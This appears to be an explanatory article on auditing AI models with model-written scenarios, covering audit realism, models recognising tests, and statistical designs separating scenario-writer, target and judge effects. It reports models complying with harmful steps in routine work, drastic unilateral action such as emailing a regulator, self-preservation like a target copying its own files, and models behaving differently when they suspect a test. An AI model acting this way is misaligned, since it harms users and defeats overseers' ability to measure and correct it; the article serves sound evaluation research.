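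More realistic audits led to more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less from GPT-5.5. When an audit is made more realistic, scores can change because the situation is different as well as because the model is less suspicious. These audits had become subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was explicit in the blunter audits, but it now went along with harmful steps inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier bad behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic audits no longer put it in that position.

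### Running the target in a real coding program

Ahlqvist and colleagues' other technique, DISH, places the target inside a real coding program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The program supplies the real system prompt, tools and automatic reminders, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' output. On 24 coding instructions, half of them rewordings of the other half, DISH raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Smaller gains on three other targets were not statistically significant.

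The researchers report that combining DISH with critique refinement tripled the win rate overall, although the ratio varied widely between targets. For GPT-5.5, the win rate reached 9 per cent. DISH alone did not reduce the targets' remarks about testing, but adding critique refinement did, cutting the awareness score for Opus 4.7 from 31 to 1.

Audits could still be told apart from real use even when they were based on ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared the results with the originals. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best win rate from either technique was below 20 per cent. UK AISI's more encouraging result with real tasks came from older models and a different set-up, so it may not hold for newer targets.

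### Whether a stronger scenario writer solves the problem

A stronger auditor can help by making the scenario more realistic. In Slater and colleagues' reward-hacking audits, judges rated realism at an average of 8.55 and 8.30 out of 10 for the two targets when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, and 6.78 and 6.25 when Grok 4.5 was. Changing the target moved the rating by about half a point at most. Giving Grok 4.5 a real codebase closed most of the gap between the auditors, raising its ratings to 8.27 and 7.48. In the sycophancy audits, the two auditors' ratings were much closer, ranging from 8.2 to 8.7. The three judges agreed poorly about realism, partly because most ratings fell in a narrow band.

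Ahlqvist and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger auditor alone raises the win rate only slightly. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the win rate was 10 per cent when another copy of Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor and 12 per cent when the stronger Opus 4.7 was, though the two sets of instructions differed slightly. When Opus 4.7 was both auditor and target, the win rate was only 3 per cent. A newer model may write better scenarios, but it may also be better at recognising them as tests when it is the target.

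A cheap auditor can do well if it starts from real material. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had DeepSeek V4 Flash simulate the user and the tools for at most three further exchanges. They chose this auditor partly for its low cost. The targets were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

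| Transcripts | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original sessions | 43% |
| Sessions continued by the auditor | 42% |
| Audits the same auditor wrote from scratch | 29% |

Across 90 of the continued sessions, the choice of session accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in win rate, while the choice of target accounted for 0.3 per cent. This supports the view that realism comes mainly from the material rather than the model being tested.

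The judge was also DeepSeek V4 Flash, which makes the result less impressive. It ranked audits written from scratch as more realistic than real sessions 29 per cent of the time, far more often than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did in Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments. A stronger judge might have noticed where the real session ended. Because the auditor's approach was gentle, some targets never met the temptation. In several runs of a scenario about borrowing a colleague's login, for example, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the login.

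### What silence about testing can show

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's remarks about testing as a lower limit on its awareness, and its ability to pick out tests when asked as closer to an upper limit. The two measures can differ widely. After 11 rounds of criticism per action, Opus 4.7's awareness score fell from 19 to less than 1, but its win rate rose only from 3 to 11 per cent. It had almost stopped mentioning tests, yet it could still pick out the audit in 89 per cent of comparisons. It may have recognised the audits without saying so, or only when asked.

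Models sometimes suggest that they are being tested even when a request is real, so such remarks do not prove that a scenario is flawed either. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, and each model suggested that it was being tested in about 1 per cent of cases. Lim and Neo found possible suspicion in one of 100 real coding sessions and in five of their 900 audits. A target that never mentions testing may not suspect it, may suspect it without saying so, or may be unable to show its reasoning. A low rate of remarks may be no higher than the rate in real use.

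Evaluators can discard the runs in which the target says it suspects a test. When Gupta and colleagues removed runs with high scores for evaluation awareness, unrealism or invalidity from a test of self-preferential bias in Sonnet 4.5, the elicitation rate rose slightly. This filtering misses runs in which the target is suspicious but doesn't say so. It can also change the mix of scenarios, since the discarded runs probably include many of the most extreme situations. If two targets become suspicious in different scenarios, their scores would then come from different sets of scenarios.

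Developers sometimes decide that a model's awareness of being tested has made a result unusable. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because Haiku showed many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. The test suite consisted of many similar versions of those scenarios, so Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognised them when it didn't say so.

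More recent system cards describe the same difficulty. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, reports that the model remarked on testing significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations, its patterns of activity as it processes text, could largely distinguish tests from real use, though it has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), updated in September, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

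Examining a model's internal representations requires access to its weights, the numbers that training produces. An outside evaluator who tests Sonnet 5 through Anthropic's public service can observe only the model's behaviour, remarks and answers to direct questions.

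## How to separate the scenario writer's influence from the target's behaviour

An outside evaluator without access to a target's internals can still replace the ideation model, which writes the scenarios, and see whether the score changes. Suppose one ideation model writes 100 versions of the server scenario, and the only target tested copies its files in 40 of them. The target may be unusually prone to self-preservation, or the scenarios may make copying so tempting that most models would do it. More scenarios from the same ideation model would not help show which explanation is right.

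Adding a second target only partly solves the problem. If the second target copies its files in 20 of the 100 scenarios, the two targets differ on this writer's scenarios. The difference might be smaller or reversed with another writer's scenarios.

### The parts of a score

An evaluator can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + ideation effect + target effect + interaction + judge effect + noise

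The overall mean is the average score over every ideation model, target and judge in the experiment. The ideation effect is how much one writer's scenarios raise or lower scores across all targets. The target effect is how far one target scores above or below the overall mean, averaged over all writers, and it is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

The interaction is the part of a pairing's result that the separate effects of the writer and the target don't explain. If a writer often uses bad scientific arguments and a target is easily swayed by them, the pairing will produce more misbehaviour than the two separate effects predict. Self-bias is also an interaction, because it arises only when the writer and the target are the same model.

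The judge effect is the judge's general strictness or leniency. It cancels out when an evaluator compares two targets scored by the same judge. The formula is a simplification, though, because a judge can also favour particular targets. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, Ma, Feng and colleagues had three judges score the same runs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but gave other agents rates only 1.3 points higher. The 5.5-point difference would not cancel out in a comparison between a Qwen agent and another agent.

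Noise covers everything else. A target can behave differently on a second run, a judge can change its score, and a writer can by chance produce a few unusually tempting scenarios. Evaluators can underestimate noise by accident. Anand (2026) asked judges to score the same responses repeatedly in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, but at first 99.8 per cent of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of an earlier answer. If Anand had not noticed, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

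In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) estimated several of these effects for SimpleAudit, Simula's auditing tool. They tested targets of three sizes, in ordinary versions and versions with the tendency to refuse removed. They used auditors and judges of four sizes, leaving out combinations in which either was weaker than the target. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these values need not add up to 1). When the team added a GPT-5 model as an auditor and judge, the auditor's value rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

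Gautam and colleagues conclude that differences between judges mostly cancel out when targets are compared, but differences between auditors do not. However, their statistical model had no interaction term, so it could not measure how much each auditor favoured particular targets. It also had no term for the scenario writer, because every run used the same eight scenarios. They explain that estimating the scenarios' effect separately would have taken many more scenario sets and runs than was feasible.

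### When the ranking depends on the writer

The interaction between writer and target matters most because it can change which target looks better. In this hypothetical example, two writers each produce a set of server scenarios, and the evaluator runs both sets on two targets.

| Elicitation rate (hypothetical) | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 40% | 20% |
| Writer B | 20% | 30% |

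Target 1 looks worse on writer A's scenarios and better on writer B's. The interaction contrast measures how much the gap between the targets changes with the writer:

(40 − 20) − (20 − 30) = 30 points

The other effects are small. The overall mean is 27.5 per cent, and the two writers average 30 and 25 per cent, as do the two targets. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would conclude that neither the writer nor the target made much difference.

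The next table shows the opposite case, in which writer B's scenarios are simply milder.

| Elicitation rate (hypothetical) | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 40% | 20% |
| Writer B | 25% | 5% |

Every rate falls by 15 points, but target 1 remains 20 points worse, so the interaction contrast is zero. Scenarios from either writer would be enough to choose between the targets, but one writer's scenarios alone would not show how often a target misbehaves in general.

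Many real results will fall between these cases. If writer B's scenarios halved both rates, to 20 and 10 per cent, the contrast would be 10 points even though the ranking and the ratio between the targets stayed the same. That counts as an interaction if the evaluator compares differences between the rates, but not if the evaluator compares ratios. A reversed ranking is an interaction on either measure.

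Large interactions occur in safety testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks with four kinds of supporting software, and attributed about 59 per cent of the random variation in scores to the interaction between model and benchmark. The benchmarks measured different behaviours, so the figure would probably be lower for several writers testing a single behaviour.

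### Running every writer's scenarios on every target

A crossed design runs each writer's scenarios on every target. CoC-Seduce does this with three writers and 22 targets. To isolate the writers' influence, the evaluator has to keep the rollout model, the judge and any filtering the same. Swapping Petri's auditor would not isolate it, because the auditor is also the rollout model.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the writers start from the behaviour description or expand a shared set of outlines. If they start from the description, the ideation effect includes each writer's choice of situations. With shared outlines, the comparison shows only the effect of their wording and details.

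Two writers are enough to reveal a large interaction, but they may not be enough to rank the targets reliably. Anand works with a formula for judges that also applies to writers if the evaluator treats them as a sample of the writers that could have been used:

error variance = interaction variance ÷ number of writers + remaining variance ÷ number of scenarios

The first part does not shrink as the number of scenarios grows. The smallest difference between two targets that is clearly distinguishable from zero is about:

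1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Suppose the interaction typically moves a target's rate by 5 points in either direction, and the true rates are about 30 per cent. With 200 scenarios from one writer, the smallest clear difference is 16.5 points. Increasing that to 1,000 scenarios from the same writer lowers it only to 14.4 points, while splitting the original 200 equally among four writers lowers it to 11.3 points.

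Anand found this pattern with judges, using 350,000 scores and measuring reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, with the benchmark's own scoring instructions, two judges and 30 questions were as reliable (0.75) as one judge and 77 questions. With one judge, no number of questions could raise reliability to 0.80. The limit depended on which judges Anand included. With a generic marking scheme, it was 0.600 for a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak judge, and 0.798 for the six current models. An estimate of the interaction between writers and targets would also depend on which writers were chosen.

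Crossing can only detect differences between the writers, so it will not reveal situations that they all leave out. Adding scenarios written by people or taken from real conversations as another "writer" partly addresses this.

### How many scenarios to run

An interaction is harder to detect than a difference between two rates, because it combines the uncertainty of four. For a yes-or-no result, the number of scenarios needed from each writer is roughly:

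7.84 × sum of rate × (1 − rate) ÷ difference²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For the first hypothetical table, the sum over the four cells is 0.77, so the 30-point interaction contrast requires:

7.84 × 0.77 ÷ 0.30² ≈ 67 scenarios

| Question | Difference | Scenarios per writer |
|---|---|---|
| Is target 1 worse on writer A's scenarios? | 20 points | 78 |
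| Is target 2 worse on writer B's scenarios? | 10 points | 290 |
| Does the gap depend on the writer? | 30 points | 67 |
| Would a contrast half as large show up? | 15 points | 268 |

About 70 scenarios per writer would therefore be enough to show that the gap between the targets changes. Confirming that the ranking reverses would take about 290, because writer B's 10-point difference is harder to establish. These figures treat the results as independent. Running the same scenarios on both targets usually reduces the number needed, because a scenario that is tempting for both raises both rates, and its effect cancels out when the rates are compared.

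The evaluator should count distinct scenarios rather than runs. If a scenario nearly always brings out the behaviour, repeating it ten times adds little information. The effective number of runs is:

total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation between runs of one scenario)

With ten scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent ones. More runs of the same ten scenarios could never raise that number above 20. Slightly altered versions of a scenario have much the same problem. When Gupta and colleagues tested groups of five altered versions in Bloom, scores within a group varied in the same way as scores from repeated runs. A set of 50 scenarios made by altering ten basic ones may therefore be closer to ten independent scenarios than to 50.

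Published error bars often cover only repeated runs. Ma and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 agent through their benchmark three times, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The agent succeeded in about 41.5 per cent of the 258 scenarios. If those scenarios are a sample of the ones the software could have written, the standard error is about 3 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, explains that agreement between runs with one prompt and one model applies only to that combination.

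### What happened when GPT-5.4 rewrote Gemini's scenarios

MM-ToolSandBox provides the most direct published test of replacing the scenario writer. In a typical scenario, a user sends photographs or screenshots over several messages, and the agent must read them and carry out a task in simulated apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned and wrote the released scenarios. To test whether this had affected the results, Ma and colleagues gave the same outlines to GPT-5.4, which wrote new conversations and app data. The images, their order and the type of reasoning required stayed the same.

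| Agent | Success on Gemini's scenarios | Success on GPT-5.4's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37% | 36% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 35% | 26% |

The ranking was largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.80. GPT-5.4 and Qwen swapped places, but their interaction contrast was only 7 points, with a standard error of nearly 10 if the runs are treated as independent. This agreement is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because with only four agents, two random orders would match at least this well one time in six.

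Ma and colleagues also found no family advantage, since GPT-5.4 did worse on its own scenarios than on Gemini's. But the GPT-written set was harder for all the agents, so the size of each agent's drop matters too. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 8 points and the other agents' by an average of 6.3, which still shows no sign of an advantage. The margin of error on that comparison is about 15 points either way, however, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. It also included no Gemini agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come a close second in the main results, with 48.1 per cent to Claude 4.5 Opus's 48.8, and testing it on GPT-5.4's scenarios would have shown whether writing the benchmark had helped it.

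GPT-5.4 failed to produce valid data for 80 of the 258 outlines, and an automated critic rejected 78 of the remaining 178 scenarios. The table therefore covers only the 100 outlines (39 per cent) that GPT-5.4 turned into acceptable scenarios. On Gemini's versions of those outlines, three of the four agents scored 1 to 3 points higher than on the full benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 2.5 points lower, so the retained outlines were not much easier on average. It is unknown how the agents would have ranked if GPT-5.4 had also written acceptable scenarios for the other 158.

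The two sets also went through different checks. For the released scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus had to complete each task with access to the expected results, and then a person reviewed it. The GPT-5.4 set had neither check, so it probably contains some tasks that no agent could complete. For this reason, Ma and colleagues don't interpret the lower scores, and the experiment can show whether the ranking stayed the same but can't measure the ideation effect. Because Gemini planned the outlines for both writers, any situations it tends to leave out were missing from both sets.

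### Two smaller checks

Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) replaced the scenario writer in *IDP-Bench*, a test of privacy. Each scenario involves information about several people, such as a group photograph, and the target is asked who is affected and whether sharing the information would be appropriate. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the 97 scenarios in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 new ones for comparison, of which 17 passed the automated checks.

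Average accuracy across the eight targets was 74.8 per cent on Qwen's scenarios and 73.4 per cent on Claude's. Hussain and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.93, but their published averages give 0.83. Both values mainly reflect the gap between large and small models. The top four targets were within 1.1 points of one another in the main test, and their order changed between the two sets of scenarios. Qwen2.5 72B rose from fourth on its own scenarios to first on Claude's, the opposite of the effect expected from self-bias.

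The similar averages hide a large change on the question closest to a behavioural test. When asked whether sharing the information would be appropriate, the targets correctly answered no 76.9 per cent of the time in the main test and 94.1 per cent on Claude's scenarios, with the same judge both times. The change of writer may not be the only cause, because the main test used five wordings of each question and the check with Claude's scenarios used one.

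*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two models to write scenarios, but only one for each area of emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four areas and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. The paper describes this as a robustness check, but it can't separate the writer's effect from the area's. If scores were lower in GPT-5.4's areas, those areas might be harder or GPT-5.4 might write harder scenarios.

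Huang and colleagues handled the simulated user better. Their main result was that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice, by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale. They repeated the comparison with simulated users from three model families. GPT-5 was worse each time, but the gap ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points depending on which model played the user.

### Planted behaviours and stable rankings

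A crossed design shows whether results differ between scenario writers, but not which results are correct. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's results with a known answer by testing it on Claude models with planted traits, and it detected nine of the ten. For each trait, Bloom ran three sets of 50 conversations with each version of the model. The models playing the user and judging the transcripts were not given the hidden instructions that produced the traits. Giving Bloom example transcripts made no noticeable difference.

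This is good evidence that Bloom responds to the target and not only to its own scenarios. But the test was easier than a real evaluation, because the team used the same description to instruct the altered model and to generate the scenarios. The test therefore could not show whether Bloom would miss forms of the behaviour that the description left out.

It also could not show whether the ordinary model's score was accurate. In the test for encouraging emotional dependence, Bloom's summary reported concerning behaviour in 40 per cent of the ordinary model's conversations. Nobody had planted the trait in that model, so there was no correct rate to compare with. A forceful scenario writer could raise both models' scores and still leave a gap between them. Repeating the test with several ideation models would show whether it detects the planted trait with each of them and whether the ordinary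 model's score stays similar.

Checking whether rankings stay stable across settings is also useful, but Kendall's W can overstate their stability. With four settings, even random rankings produce an average W of 0.25. Gupta and colleagues' W values for self-preferential bias correspond to average rank correlations between settings of 0.58 for the number of examples, 0.51 for the length of the conversation and only 0.17 for the evaluator's reasoning effort. Only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.02), though the second was close (p = 0.06).

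None of those experiments changed the ideation model, so the stability of their results can't rule out an interaction between writer and target. A stable ranking also would not show that the rates themselves were right. Gupta and colleagues also reproduced the order of four Claude models from an earlier Anthropic evaluation. They had given Bloom examples that copied that evaluation's format, so some agreement was to be expected.

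### Human review and fixed scripts

People can catch faults that automated checks miss. After the automated filtering in MM-ToolSandBox, three experts reviewed 300 scenarios. They corrected about 50 and removed 42, nearly a third of the total. In IDP-Bench, by contrast, the model that wrote the scenarios also judged whether they were realistic and fitted the definition, and it passed all 100.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built a test of 904 scenarios from situations written by people and material generated with Bloom and Petri. Reviewers screened every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and relevance to the behaviour being tested. Separate raters then assessed 100 scenarios, with five raters per scenario. Their average scores on a five-point scale were 4.17 for whether the scenario tested the intended behaviour and 3.86 for whether it was likely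 to occur in real use.

Reviewers can't easily spot situations that are missing from the scenarios they are given. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their collection may still have systematic gaps. Reviewers also can't tell from reading a scenario that it will be easier for one target than another. They have their own preferences too, so screening can change the mix of situations.

A fixed script removes another source of differences between targets, because the rollout model can't push one harder than another if every target receives exactly the same message. But the evaluator learns only how the target responds to that wording. In a longer conversation, a fixed second message may make no sense after an unexpected first reply, and there is no way to follow up on a weakness. An adaptive conversation allows follow-up, but part of the difference between two targets then comes from the rollout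 model's responses to them.

As a compromise, Petrova and Burden wrote the follow-up messages in advance and had a referee model decide whether the target's reply met the condition for sending each one, such as showing some initial weakness. This limits improvisation, although the referee could still make mistakes. Saving Petri Bloom's scenarios and running them with an adaptive auditor allows more variation but still gives every target the same starting situation. Neither method removes the interaction between writer and target, because the same scenario can suit one target better than another.

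### What to report

Anand's audit of 628 papers suggests that readers often lack even basic information. Only 17 to 20 per cent of the papers stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, depending on whether people or models checked the papers, and 46 to 67 per cent reported any measure of uncertainty. An evaluation with model-written scenarios needs to report further details.

| What to disclose | What it allows readers to check |
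|---|---|
| The model and version in each job | Whether a target or a close relative wrote or judged the test |
| The behaviour description, prompts, examples and settings | Whether the test measured the intended behaviour |
| How many scenarios were requested, refused, invalid, rejected and kept | Whether the surviving scenarios are a selected group |
| Any model whose results helped to select scenarios | Whether the test is unusually hard for that model |
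| The number of distinct scenarios, and the runs of each | How much independent evidence there is |
| Results for every pairing of writer and target | Whether the ranking depends on the writer |
| What the error bars include | Whether they cover new scenarios or only repeated runs |
| Who reviewed the scenarios, and what they changed | How common faults were |
| The scenarios and transcripts, where safe to release | Coverage, realism and pressure |

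Bloom's seed file covers much of the second row, but readers also need the scenarios. Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of the most severe failures alongside the average, because a good average can hide them. They also treat an evaluation with a new auditor, judge or set of scenarios as a new measuring instrument, so its scores should not be compared directly with those from the earlier version.

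Evaluators who can use only one ideation model for the full test could run a second on a smaller sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting the effect of such fixed choices alongside the main result when the study does not average over them.

For the first hypothetical table, a report might state that target 1 copied its files in 40 per cent of writer A's scenarios and 20 per cent of writer B's, while target 2 did so in 20 and 30 per cent respectively. It would add that each writer supplied 300 distinct scenarios, each target faced every scenario once, and the rollout model and judge stayed the same. If the report gave only the averages, 30 and 25 per cent, readers would probably conclude that target 2 was slightly safer, even though which target looks safer depends on which writer's scenarios they trust.
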